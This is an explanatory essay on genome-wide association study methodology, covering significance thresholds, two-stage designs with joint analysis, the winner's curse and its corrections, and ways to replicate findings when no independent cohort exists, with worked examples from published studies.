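Researchers derived the 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> significance threshold for testing common variants against one trait at a time in people of European ancestry. Many current studies depart from at least one of these conditions.

The significance threshold depends on ancestry because ancestry affects linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants. *Chapter 11: Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Bush and Moore, 2012) explains that each generation breaks up and recombines stretches of DNA. Populations outside Africa descend from relatively small founding groups, which left them with longer correlated stretches. African populations have shorter ones, so a scan of the whole genome involves more independent tests. Pe'er and colleagues estimated two million such tests for Africans, which implies a threshold of 2.5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

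Researchers do not consistently apply this stricter threshold. *Genome-wide association study identifying novel risk variants associated with glycaemic traits* (2025), a study of blood sugar and insulin in an African cohort, kept 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> on the grounds that there is no consensus on a replacement or on whether all populations should have the same threshold. It acknowledged that some of its findings could lose significance if the threshold were revised.

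The threshold can also be loosened. *Towards a Standard Threshold for Genome Wide Significance in Dogs* (Pettersson, Tengvall and Meadows, 2026) reports a shuffling analysis of 1,591 dogs that gave a threshold of 5.0 × 10<sup>-7</sup> for variants with a frequency of at least 5%, or 4.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> with variants down to 1% included. These thresholds correspond to only 100,000 to 120,000 independent tests, presumably because dog breeds descend from few founders and have very long stretches of correlated variants. Some dog studies have used the human threshold, which is about ten times stricter than they need.

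Rare variants raise the number of tests much more. A genotyping chip reads a selection of mostly common variants, while sequencing reads almost every position and finds huge numbers of rare ones. Rare and common variants are only weakly correlated, because an allele carried by one person in a thousand is a poor proxy for one carried by one in three. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* (2014) estimated the number of tests on chromosome 3 and multiplied by 15.6 to cover the genome. When a study tests common variants one at a time and rare variants in groups, the total is close to the sum of the two counts. Rare variants also have few carriers, which reduces power, and under the posterior-odds formula lower power also calls for a stricter threshold.

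Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, reported that proposals for such data ranged from 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, and thought it unclear what threshold to use for rare variants or for people of mixed ancestry. There is still no single threshold. Cheruiyot, Yang and McRae (2025), in an analysis of 348,501 UK Biobank participants, wrote that the standard threshold still needs updating for very large studies that can detect associations with rarer variants. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* (2026) calls 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> "overly generous" for its data, which are rich in rare variants. The researchers simulated 1,000 traits with no genetic basis, recorded the smallest P-value for each, and set the threshold for single-variant tests at 7.17 × 10<sup>-9</sup>,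 equivalent to correcting for about seven million independent tests.

*Haploinsufficiency of ITSN1 is associated with a substantial increased risk* (2025), a sequencing study of Parkinson's disease, used a threshold of 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. To check it, the researchers shuffled the labels of cases and controls, and the smallest P-value for any single variant was 5.4 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. They also tested genes using only synonymous variants, which do not alter the protein and so should rarely affect disease, and the smallest P-value was 4.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. A single shuffle cannot establish a threshold precisely, but the smallest P-value from either check was more than 50 times the threshold.

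The right threshold is harder to judge when a study tests many traits. Huffman compares two studies of how heart rate responds to exercise, both using the same UK Biobank data. One used a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. The other analyzed six measures (the rise in heart rate and the recovery at five time points), so it divided that threshold by six to get 8.3 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. This was probably too strict, since the five recovery measures were only ten seconds apart and must have been strongly correlated. With thousands of traits, the correction becomes severe. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) set the threshold for a UK Biobank project on blood proteins at 1.7 × 10<sup>-11</sup>, which is 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> divided by roughly the number of proteins measured, about 2,900.

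Whether testing more traits requires a stricter threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to avoid even one false positive, the threshold must become stricter with every additional trait. If the aim is a high proportion of true findings, it can stay the same, provided the additional traits have as many detectable associations as the first. Testing six such traits produces six times as many false findings but also six times as many true ones, so the proportion of true findings stays the same. The Wellcome Trust consortium used the same threshold for each of its seven diseases, without correcting for the number of diseases. The stricter approach makes more sense when researchers suspect that most of their traits have few associations to find. However, it requires a known number of tests, and a process that keeps generating new hypotheses has no fixed number.

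### What a strict threshold costs

Some real associations narrowly miss the threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. In a 2012 analysis, researchers searched the catalog of genome-wide studies for associations with P-values between 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. They found 34 and obtained later genome-wide data for 26. With the new data added, 19 of the 26 (73%) passed the threshold. If the other seven were all false, 27% of borderline associations were false, with a confidence interval of 12% to 48%. The researchers suggested that the threshold could perhaps be relaxed.

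The success rate of 73% may be too high because the researchers combined the new data with the original result, so an association that started just short of the threshold needed only slight support to cross it. The rate may also be too low, since an association that failed to cross the threshold could still be true, and two of the seven failures had P-values of 10<sup>-6</sup> or less.

On the consortium's assumptions, the posterior-odds formula gives odds of 50 to 1 that an association is true at a threshold of 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. These odds are an average for all associations below the threshold, including those with extremely small P-values. Associations that only just pass are much less likely to be true, so a false rate of 27% is consistent with the formula.

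Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, measured the effect of relaxing the threshold more directly. They checked findings from early genome-wide studies of five traits against much larger later studies of the same traits. They counted an early finding as true if it closely tracked a variant that reached 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in the larger study. Then they relaxed the threshold for the early studies tenfold, to 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>.

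| Trait | People in early study | Regions found at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | Regions added at 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | True among those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 133,653 | 157 | 61 | 60 |
| Body mass index | 123,865 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| HDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| LDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Triglycerides | 19,840 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

For height and body mass index, the strict threshold excluded 75 true regions and one false one. For the three blood fats, whose study was much smaller, four of the ten regions added by the looser threshold were false. These results make the looser threshold look somewhat better than it is, because the participants in each early study were also in the later one, so a chance association could appear in both. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated studies in which they knew which regions were true. In the simulations, 90–93% of the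 additional regions were true for the two large studies and 77–87% for the three smaller ones. The posterior-odds formula predicts this pattern, because larger samples have more power.

Chen and colleagues also tried controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, instead of the chance of making any error. They kept the strongest variant from each region and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the P-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For a target rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05 times the rank, divided by the total number of regions tested. The region with the largest P-value that falls within its limit counts as a finding, as do all regions ranked before it. In the early height study, this raised the number of true regions found from 157 to 351 and added only two false ones.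 In simulations, the actual false discovery rate for height was 6.8%, a little above the target.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what researchers do next and on the size of the study. Chen and colleagues recommend the strict threshold in studies of modest size and when each finding leads to expensive work, such as breeding an animal model. They consider a looser one acceptable in large studies when the next step is a statistical analysis of many genes together, which a few false positives will hardly affect.

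However, relaxing the threshold recovers only a small part of what a study misses. The later study of height, with nearly 700,000 people, found 1,100 regions. The early study had found 157 at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and would have found 217 at 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. It had too few participants to detect most of the rest.

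## Dividing participants between discovery and replication

A team with a fixed number of participants has to decide how many to scan and how many to hold back for replication. Scanning more people increases the power to detect associations but leaves fewer in whom to check the results. In the 2000s, many teams scanned only some of their participants because they could not afford to run a genome-wide chip on everyone.

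### The two-stage procedure

Teams usually scanned some of the participants and tested only the most promising SNPs in the rest. Suppose a team has 5,000 cases, 5,000 controls and a chip that reads 500,000 SNPs. At one of these SNPs, an allele with a frequency of 30% multiplies the odds of the disease by 1.2. The team could proceed as follows.

1. It runs the chip on 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls, the discovery sample.
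2. It carries forward every SNP with a P-value below 0.01. About 5,000 SNPs will pass by chance. The SNP that matters has an 88% chance of being among those carried forward.
3. It tests only these SNPs in the other 3,000 cases and 3,000 controls, using a custom panel.
4. It corrects for the number carried forward. Dividing 0.05 by 5,000 gives a threshold of 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, and an SNP counts only if the same allele is associated with the disease as in the first stage.

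The threshold in step 2 is lenient because the team cannot recover an SNP it drops, whereas a false positive requires only one more test. The prostate cancer SNP that ranked 24,223rd in its first sample was kept because the researchers carried forward about 27,000 SNPs.

This design needs about 2.03 billion genotype measurements, compared with 5 billion for running the chip on everyone. The financial saving is smaller, because each measurement on a custom panel costs more than one on a mass-produced chip. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) describes the cheapest design when a custom-panel measurement costs 17.5 times as much as a chip measurement. Researchers scan 30% of the participants and carry forward about 1,850 of 500,000 SNPs. The genotyping then costs 40% as much as in a one-stage study with the same power, although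 on these figures the researchers have to recruit about 16% more people. More typical designs scan about half the participants, carry forward about 0.1% of the SNPs and save about 50% of the genotyping cost.

### Judging the stages separately or together

Step 4 evaluates each SNP using only the second-stage data. The first-stage data are used only to select which SNPs go forward. This wastes information, because an SNP that barely qualified is treated the same as one with a very small first-stage P-value.

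The alternative is a joint analysis, which combines the evidence from both stages. It uses z-scores. A z-score is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how far a result lies from no effect relative to the noise. A z of 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a P-value of 0.05, and a z of 5.45 to 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. The joint statistic is

z = √π z<sub>1</sub> + √(1−π) z<sub>2</sub>

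where π is the share of participants in stage one, and z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the z-scores from the two stages. The formula uses square roots because the expected z-score for a real effect grows with the square root of the sample size. They also keep the noise in the combined score at the same level as in an ordinary z-score.

In the example, π is 0.4. Suppose an SNP has a z-score of 3.9 in the first stage and 4.0 in the second. The second-stage P-value is about 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, which misses the threshold of 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The joint z-score is 0.632 × 3.9 + 0.775 × 4.0, or about 5.57, which gives a P-value of about 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

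The joint analysis has to meet a stricter threshold, because it reuses the data that selected the SNPs. The team must correct for all 500,000 SNPs instead of the 5,000 it carried forward, which gives 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Even so, the joint analysis is considerably more likely to detect the allele:

| Design | Threshold | Chance of detecting the allele |
|---|---|---|
| Chip on all 10,000 people | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 72% |
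| Two stages, analyzed jointly | 1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> for the combined data | 68% |
| Two stages, second judged alone | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> in the second stage | 55% |

In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, Skol and colleagues (2006) found that joint analysis almost always has more power than treating the second stage as a replication study, which was the standard practice at the time. This was true even when the size of the effect differed between the stages. They recommended joint analysis for all two-stage genome-wide studies, especially those that scan at least 30% of the participants in the first stage and carry forward at least 1% of the SNPs. The advantage is smaller when fewer participants are scanned, because the first stage then adds less information, and when fewer SNPs are carried forward, because the second stage then needs a milder correction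 for multiple testing and has more power by itself.

Kraft and colleagues point out that the main purpose of the two-stage design is to save money. A team that could afford it would do better to test every SNP in everyone, as the table also shows. People often misunderstand this because testing fewer SNPs in the second stage might seem to increase power by reducing the correction for multiple testing.

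Joint analysis gives up the independent check. Suppose a laboratory fault in the first stage gives an SNP a z-score of 7.5, and the second stage gives it 1.0, which is very weak evidence of an association. The joint z-score is about 5.5, so the SNP passes. A team that judged the second stage alone would have rejected it.

For this reason, Thomas and colleagues insist that a two-stage design is only a cheaper way to make discoveries, and that the results still need replication in a separate study. Many geneticists, however, call any second stage a replication. Some journals worried that studies which scanned everyone at once had no replication sample, but in Thomas and colleagues' view, a two-stage study with a joint analysis has none either.

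A team can report both the second-stage result and the combined result. *Genome-Wide Association of Body Fat Distribution in African Ancestry Populations* (2013) first tested whether the second-stage effects pointed in the same direction as those in the first stage, then combined the stages and applied the 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> threshold. A reader can then see whether the new participants' data support the association or are just too weak to cancel out the first-stage result.

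The second stage can also use a different design to catch a possible error in the first. Thomas and colleagues describe a plan for breast and colorectal cancer in which the first stage compares cases with unrelated controls and the second compares them with siblings or cousins. Population stratification could produce a false association in the first comparison but not in the second. The team has to analyze the second stage separately to get the full benefit, because a score that combines both stages would include the bias from the first.

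### The winner's curse

Either analysis is subject to the winner's curse, the overestimation that made the PPARG variant seem to triple the risk of diabetes. Suppose a variant affects a disease, and its z-score in studies of a given size averages 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Genome-wide significance requires a z-score of 5.45, so chance has to add at least 0.95, which happens 17% of the time. In the studies that reach significance, the z-score averages about 5.98, which is 33% too high. An odds ratio of 1.20 would look like about 1.27.

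The overestimate shrinks quickly as power rises:

| True expected z-score | Power at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | Average z-score if significant | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.78 | 93% |
| 4.5 | 17% | 5.98 | 33% |
| 6 | 71% | 6.48 | 8% |
| 8 | 99% | 8.02 | under 1% |

A study can have little chance of detecting any particular variant and still be likely to detect at least one. Liu and colleagues consider a trait influenced by 20 variants that each explain 1% of its variation. A scan of 4,000 people has about 10% power to detect a given variant but an 88% chance of detecting at least one. A second study of 4,000 people has only about 49% power to detect the variant found in the first, even at a threshold of 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Discovery is easy because any of the 20 variants counts, and chance is likely to have strengthened the signal of the one found.

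*The projack* illustrates this pattern with real data from a scan for psoriasis genes. The original researchers tested 480,000 SNPs in 1,350 cases and 1,400 controls, then retested 10 of the strongest associations in 5,000 cases and 5,000 controls. All 10 odds ratios moved closer to 1. The largest, 2.78, moved comparatively little, as expected for an effect big enough to pass the threshold without much luck.

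### How large the replication sample should be

The winner's curse matters most when a team plans its replication sample. Suppose the team that found the variant with a z-score of 5.98 tests it and 19 others again, in a new sample half the size of the discovery sample. The team divides 0.05 by 20 to get a p-value threshold of 0.0025. The test is one-sided because only an effect in the original direction counts, so the variant needs a z-score of about 2.81 to replicate.

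Halving the sample divides the expected z-score by √2. If the team takes its discovery result at face value, it expects a z-score of 4.23 and calculates that it has 92% power. But the true expected z-score was 4.5 at discovery, so it is 3.18 at replication, and the actual power is about 65%. If all 20 variants were like this one, the team would expect 18 or 19 to replicate, but only about 13 would. It might then dismiss six or seven real associations as false because it had recruited too few people. To get the 92% power it planned for, it needs a replication sample 88% as large as the discovery sample.

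The estimates from the replication sample are free of this bias only if the team reports all of them. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) discusses follow-up estimates that were inflated because the original researchers had reported only the SNPs that replicated. In the example above, successful replication attempts have an average z-score of about 3.76 instead of 3.18, an overestimate of 18%. This bias is smaller than the one at discovery because the replication threshold is easier to pass.

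### Correcting the estimate

A team that has yet to recruit its replication sample can try to correct the discovery estimate mathematically. The best-known method, conditional likelihood, takes account of the fact that nobody would be looking at the estimate if it had not passed the threshold. For an observed z-score z and a threshold c, it calculates

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

for every possible true value μ, and chooses the μ that makes L largest. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. The top of the fraction measures how well μ explains the observed score. The bottom is the probability that a study would pass the threshold, in either direction, if μ were true. Dividing by it favors smaller values of μ, since a small effect that passed the threshold must have had an inflated score.

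With a threshold of 5.45, the method reduces an observed z-score of 7 only to about 6.8, but it reduces a score of 5.5 to about 0.4. It reduces a score of 5.98 to 4.5, which is exactly right in the worked case because 5.98 was the average score among the successful studies. About 60% of those studies have scores below 5.98, and the method overcorrects all of them.

Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, tested how much this matters in practice. They divided UK Biobank participants at random into two groups of about 166,000, found significant SNPs in one group, and used the estimates from the other group as a stand-in for the true effects. They did this for body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes, then swapped the groups, which gave six comparisons. In five of the six, the conditional-likelihood estimate had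 a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

Their own method did better. It adds random noise to the estimate for every SNP, ranks the simulated results, and measures how far the top-ranked ones exceed the estimates they came from. It then subtracts a similar amount from the real top-ranked results. For height and body mass index, this reduced the mean squared error by 40% on average. The diabetes data contained too few independent associations for a fair test, and Forde and colleagues suggest that such methods need at least 30. This limits their usefulness, because studies with few findings often have low power, and the bias is greatest when power is low.

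Researchers still use conditional likelihood. *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* (2024) applied it to variants selected by their P-values. *Genome-wide association study of cerebellar volume provides insights into heritable mechanisms* (2022) used a version that also draws on the replication data. It used the corrected effects to calculate how many of its 37 leading variants would be expected to replicate at the available sample size, and compared that with how many did. The simplest precaution when planning a sample size is to assume an effect well below the published one.

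### How falling costs changed the design

Two-stage studies suited a period when genome-wide scans were affordable but still expensive. The Broad Institute's *After a decade of genome-wide association studies, a new phase of discovery* recounts that soon after the HapMap catalog appeared in 2005, companies began producing chips that could read hundreds of thousands of SNPs at once. The cost of these chips was the main constraint, so teams used them on some participants and tested only selected SNPs in the rest.

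Then the price of chips fell, and a second stage saved less money. The saving shrank fastest for teams with several questions to answer. Thomas and colleagues give the example of the Southern California Children's Health Study, whose researchers wanted to find genes that affect asthma and lung development. They also wanted to know which of these genes interact with air pollution or tobacco smoke, and which have different effects in Hispanic and non-Hispanic children. Carrying forward enough SNPs for every question would have required a custom panel of at least 12,000 SNPs, which would have cost almost as much as the full chip. The researchers therefore ran the full chip on all participants, as did most of the 13 centers in their consortium.

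Once several groups had scanned all their participants, each had results for nearly every SNP that another group might want to check, so they could exchange results without genotyping anyone else. Three teams studying type 2 diabetes did this before publishing. They first looked up each other's strongest associations and tested them in further samples, and later combined all three scans in full. Kraft and colleagues calculate that the largest scan had 13% power to detect an allele with a frequency of 40% and an odds ratio of 1.2 at a significance threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. Adding the second scan raised this to 55%, and adding the third raised it to 82%.

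When researchers combine whole scans in this way, no separate replication sample remains. Kraft and colleagues accept such a meta-analysis as a substitute for one, provided the combined evidence is strong and consistent across the studies. Consistency needs checking because the usual pooling method can give a very small P-value when only one large study shows the association. Inconsistency can also be informative. A signal in the gene FTO was among the strongest in one of the diabetes scans but did not appear in another, for which the researchers had chosen cases and controls with similar body mass index. FTO raises the risk of diabetes by raising body weight, so this matching removed the effect.

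Biobanks reduced the cost of measuring the trait. *LabWAS* (Goldstein, Weinstock and colleagues, 2020) took 70 kinds of laboratory result, such as cholesterol levels, from the medical records of 20,515 patients at Vanderbilt University and 37,354 at the University of Michigan. Doctors had ordered the tests for ordinary care, so the data cost the researchers very little. Combining the two biobanks produced 31 new associations. By then Vanderbilt had genotyped another 29,043 patients, in whom 22 of the 31 associations had P-values below 0.05 and effects in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 31 tests. However, the new patients came from the same hospital system and were genotyped with the same chip, so the replication was better at ruling out chance than at detecting errors in how Vanderbilt collected its data.

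Goldstein and colleagues also put the results of every association test online, including the nonsignificant ones. Another team that discovers an association in its own biobank can look up the same SNP and trait in these results within minutes, but only if both biobanks measured that trait. Even the two hospitals in this study had no common system for naming laboratory tests, and one widely used coding scheme has 21 codes for blood glucose alone, so the researchers had to match the 70 traits by hand.

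Genotyping is now cheap enough that there is little reason to leave anyone out of a scan. *BSMS205 · Genetics*, a set of university course notes from 2026, puts the price of a chip at about $30 to $50 per person. At $40 each, scanning the 6,000 second-stage participants in the earlier example would cost $240,000. The extra scanning would raise the chance of detecting the allele only from 68% to 72%, but the team could reuse the data for every other trait it had measured. Staging can still save money on whole-genome sequencing, which costs $200 to $1,000 per person according to the same notes. Thomas and colleagues proposed sequencing a small, carefully chosen group, often 48 or 96 people, to find new variants near a known association, and then testing those variants in the full sample.

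## What to do when no independent cohort exists

Teams can check each other's results only if both have measured the same trait in enough people, and sometimes one biobank has the only sizeable sample. UK Biobank recorded heart rate during a cycling test in tens of thousands of volunteers, and no other study with genetic data had nearly as many. Rare variants cause the same problem even for ordinary traits. If one person in 5,000 carries an allele, a biobank of 500,000 people has about 100 carriers, while an outside cohort of 20,000 has about four. Huffman saw few options for replicating findings in people of non-European ancestry, even for common traits, and warned that a strict replication rule would keep studies of these groups out of the leading journals or prevent their publication altogether.

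### Two studies of one exercise test

UK Biobank volunteers pedaled a stationary bike for six minutes and then rested for about a minute while electrodes recorded their heartbeat. People whose heart rate rises little during exercise, or falls slowly afterwards, tend to die earlier. In 2018 two teams used these recordings to search for genetic variants associated with these heart rate responses.

In *Genetic study links components of the autonomous nervous system to heart-rate profile*, Verweij, van de Vegte and van der Harst (2018) used all 58,818 eligible participants for discovery. They had no comparable cohort to test the results in, so they adopted a stricter significance threshold than usual, 8.3 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. They found 25 variants in 23 regions of the genome.

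Ramírez, van Duijvenboden and colleagues (2018), in *Thirty loci identified for heart rate response to exercise and recovery*, randomly divided about 67,000 participants into a discovery sample of 40,000 and a replication sample of 27,000. They removed 818 close relatives from the replication sample, because relatives on both sides of a split make the two parts less independent. Variants with P below 10<sup>-6</sup> in the discovery sample went forward to replication. Six associations with the rise in heart rate replicated, as did seven with the recovery. The team then analyzed all participants together, which added eight associations with the rise and nine with the recovery at the 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> threshold. This gave 30 associations in 22 distinct regions, since eight regions were associated with both traits.

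Huffman writes that only half of the regions significant in the full sample had reached genome-wide significance in the discovery part. The share is lower in the tables published by Ramírez and colleagues, at 7 of the 22 regions (9 of the 30 associations). Huffman may have meant the share of regions that formally replicated, which was half (11 of 22).

Of the 17 associations that did not formally replicate, only three failed the replication test. The other 14 did not qualify for it because their discovery P-values were above 10<sup>-6</sup>. Two of these, near the genes RNF220 and PAX2, had P-values for the rise in heart rate of 4.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> in the discovery sample, but 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> and 2.7 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in the smaller replication sample. If the team had swapped the two samples, it would have discovered and replicated both associations.

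All 14 associations had P-values in the replication sample that would have passed the test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked these associations for being significant in the full data. An association with a mediocre result in the first part of the data could only reach significance in the full data with strong support from the replication sample.

This loss is about as large as expected. A variant with an expected z-score of 6 in all 67,000 people has a 71% chance of reaching genome-wide significance in the full sample. When the sample is split, it has only about a 35% chance of both passing the p-value threshold of 10<sup>-6</sup> in the 40,000 and replicating in the other 27,000.

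The two teams agreed on 16 of the 23 regions that Verweij and colleagues found. Ramírez and colleagues adjusted for resting heart rate and measured heart rate recovery at one minute, while Verweij and colleagues didn't adjust for it and measured recovery at five points between 10 and 50 seconds. The agreement suggests that most of the results don't depend on these differences in analysis, but it isn't a replication, because both teams drew on the same volunteers.

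### Whether biological evidence can stand in

Huffman proposed giving more weight to biology while researchers wait for suitable cohorts. The genes ACHE and CHRM2 show why this is attractive. The nerves that slow the heart release acetylcholine. CHRM2 encodes the heart's main receptor for it, and ACHE encodes the enzyme that breaks it down. Verweij and colleagues found variants near both genes, and an earlier study of different people had linked both regions to resting heart rate. But neither region reached a p-value of 10<sup>-6</sup> in the discovery part of the split study, so a rule that accepted only formal replications would have excluded them.

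Huffman argued that journals need not always require statistical replication for common variants in very large samples, and that biological evidence could serve as an "interim silver standard" in such cases. Researchers should still seek replication and treat rare variants with more caution, to avoid repeating the false positives of the candidate-gene era.

Part of Huffman's argument is sound. A common variant that passes 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in a well-powered study is unlikely to be a chance finding, so a second sample is needed mainly to catch errors in how researchers recruited people, measured them or processed the data. (The exercise studies had less power than the argument assumes, because they included around 60,000 people each instead of hundreds of thousands.) But biological evidence is poor at catching such errors, because a variant associated with a trait only through a measurement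 error can still lie near an interesting gene.

Biological support is also easy to find. A standard check is whether a variant is associated with the activity of a gene in some tissue. *Genetic effects on gene expression across human tissues* (2017) found at least a nominal association of this kind for 92.7% of the common variants tested. Even if every true finding passed this check, passing would multiply the odds that a finding is true by only 1.08 (1 divided by 0.927). Passing a replication test at the 0.05 threshold with 80% power multiplies them by 16. *Candidate Causal Regulatory Effects by Integration of Expression QTLs* (2010) had predicted that as researchers measured gene activity in more people and more tissues, they would find an associated variant for almost every gene, and linkage disequilibrium would make unrelated signals appear to coincide.

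Stricter checks are more informative. Verweij and colleagues required the association with gene activity to have a P-value below 10<sup>-6</sup>, and the variant responsible for it to be closely correlated with the variant they had found. But they also accepted genes that were near their variant, contained a correlated variant that alters the protein, or touched the variant's region when the DNA folds. Together, these criteria gave them 36 candidate genes in 23 regions.

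Both teams then looked for a common theme. Their first tool, which takes whole regions of the genome as input, found nothing significant in either study. Each team then gave a second tool only the candidate genes, and the results implicated the nervous system. In one region, Verweij and colleagues considered both TTN, which encodes a major component of heart muscle, and CCDC141, which is involved in the development of neurons. They suggested that CCDC141 might be the relevant gene because it matched their other findings. TTN would have fitted just as well if the other genes had been related to muscle. The nervous system probably does matter here, since physiologists already knew that nerves control how heart rate responds to exercise. That makes the theme believable, but it is little evidence that any particular association is real.

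Ciesielski, Pendergrass and colleagues (2014), in *Diverse convergent evidence in the genetic analysis of complex disease*, tried to make such judgments more systematic by awarding points for evidence. A gene gets one point for a significant association, up to three more if the association is validated statistically, three for support in databases or the literature, and three for laboratory experiments. Six points or more count as strong evidence. The allele that causes sickle-cell disease, one of their examples, scores nine. It cuts the risk of severe malaria tenfold, but a genome-wide study in 2009 failed to detect it at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, partly because the SNPs on the chip tracked it poorly.

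The same system gives PPARG six points for type 2 diabetes without counting any association. PPARG is a true finding, but the serotonin transporter gene would probably also have scored six for depression in the 2000s, because it had a large literature and a link to antidepressants. Ciesielski and colleagues call their scores arbitrary and propose them as a supplement to statistical validation, which is safer than using them in its place.

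### The options in order of strength

| Option | What a positive result shows | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cohort | The association holds with different recruitment, measurement and data processing | Biases that both cohorts share |
| Later recruits to the same biobank | The association is unlikely to be due to chance or to an analysis fitted to the first sample | Errors built into the biobank's procedures |
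| Split sample | The association is unlikely to be due to chance, if the team fixed its analysis first | The same errors, and true associations lost to low power |
| Related trait | The region affects something close to the trait | Whether it affects the trait itself |
| Laboratory evidence | The gene can affect the relevant biology | Whether the variant affects the trait in people |
| Publication as preliminary | Nothing further | Everything a replication would have tested |

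The order is approximate. For example, testing a related trait in an outside cohort can expose a laboratory error that would affect both halves of a split sample.

Outside cohorts are easier to find than they were in 2018, at least for diseases that appear in ordinary medical records. The Finnish project FinnGen has linked genetic data on more than 500,000 people to their health records, and publishes summary results that anyone can download. *ReverseGWAS identifies combined phenotypes associated with a genotype in GWA studies* (Chindelevitch, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) used FinnGen to check associations found in UK Biobank between variants and combinations of diseases, such as having either of two conditions. For autoimmune diseases, 546 of 719 associations (76%) replicated, as did 111 of 205 (54%) for common diagnoses. *A scalable variational inference approach for increased mixed-model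 association power* (2025) checked UK Biobank findings against both FinnGen and Biobank Japan. The Japanese data covered 30 quantitative traits, but FinnGen could supply data only on diseases.

An outside cohort can also be too small. *Proteomic analysis of 92 circulating proteins and their effects in cardiometabolic diseases* (2023) retested 488 UK Biobank associations between variants and blood proteins. In the new data, 79.5% had P below 0.05, but only 41.8% passed a threshold corrected for the number of tests. Of the study's own associations, 95.6% passed a similarly strict threshold in UK Biobank. This rate was probably higher because UK Biobank had measured the proteins in 54,206 people.

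Many teams with access to a second biobank now use it to increase power rather than to replicate findings. *Systematic common and rare variant association testing in 392,030 whole genomes* (Lu, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,602 traits in All of Us, a US program that has sequenced whole genomes from a diverse population, and then pooled the results with UK Biobank's, for a combined sample of up to 786,871. Of the associations it found between traits and genes disabled by rare variants, 193 were significant only after pooling. Neither biobank can therefore replicate these at the same threshold, and they involve the rare variants about which Huffman urged most caution. *Meta-analysis of Cannabis Use Identifies Shared Genetic Loci* (2026) also pools the two biobanks.

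Other teams report results from several biobanks side by side. *Alcohol consumption and risk of cancer* (2025), which uses genetic variants to study the effects of drinking, draws on UK Biobank, FinnGen, All of Us and the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Million Veteran Program. The Million Veteran Program is particularly useful for studying groups that are underrepresented in other biobanks, because it includes many African American and Hispanic participants. However, most of its participants are men.

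If a biobank is still growing, a team can use everyone available for discovery and test its findings in the next release of data. Goldstein and colleagues did this with Vanderbilt's later patients. This avoids the loss of power from splitting the sample, and nobody can have adjusted the analysis to fit data that did not yet exist. UK Biobank's imaging program offered similar opportunities as it grew from almost 40,000 people in the early-2020 release of brain scans to about 100,000 people scanned by 2026. The exercise studies could not do this because the recordings they used were made in 2013 or earlier.

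Splitting a biobank into discovery and replication samples works best when it is large enough for both parts to have good power. *Genome-wide association studies of brain imaging phenotypes in UK Biobank* (Elliott, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) found 148 groups of associations that replicated at P below 0.05, compared with 21 expected by chance. *An expanded set of genome-wide association studies of brain imaging phenotypes* (Smith, Douaud and colleagues, 2021) used 22,138 people for discovery and 11,086 for replication, and found 1,282 groups, of which 692 replicated. These figures show that most of the replicated findings are not due to chance. However, Huffman notes that the two parts of a split biobank were collected, processed and checked together, so they are arguably not independent.

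This matters especially for traits that AI systems define. *A review of self-supervised imaging phenotypes for genome-wide association studies* (Patel, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which a model learns, without human labels, to compress each medical image into a set of numbers that researchers then treat as traits. Every study in the review used UK Biobank. Five of the 11 studies in its table did not test their findings in separate participants. In a study of heart shape, 28 of 49 genomic regions replicated in a held-out sample of 5,470 people.

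A model of this kind may pick up differences between scanners or traces of ancestry along with anatomy. Such an error would replicate in a random split, because people in both parts were scanned on the same machines. One team instead split participants by ancestry. They discovered 14 regions in 36,000 white British people and tested them in 5,395 others. Only one replicated, but the second sample was too small and too different to show that the others were false. Patel and colleagues consider a held-out split weaker than a separate cohort, and point to the German National Cohort, which has whole-body scans of about 30,000 people and is now sequencing genomes.

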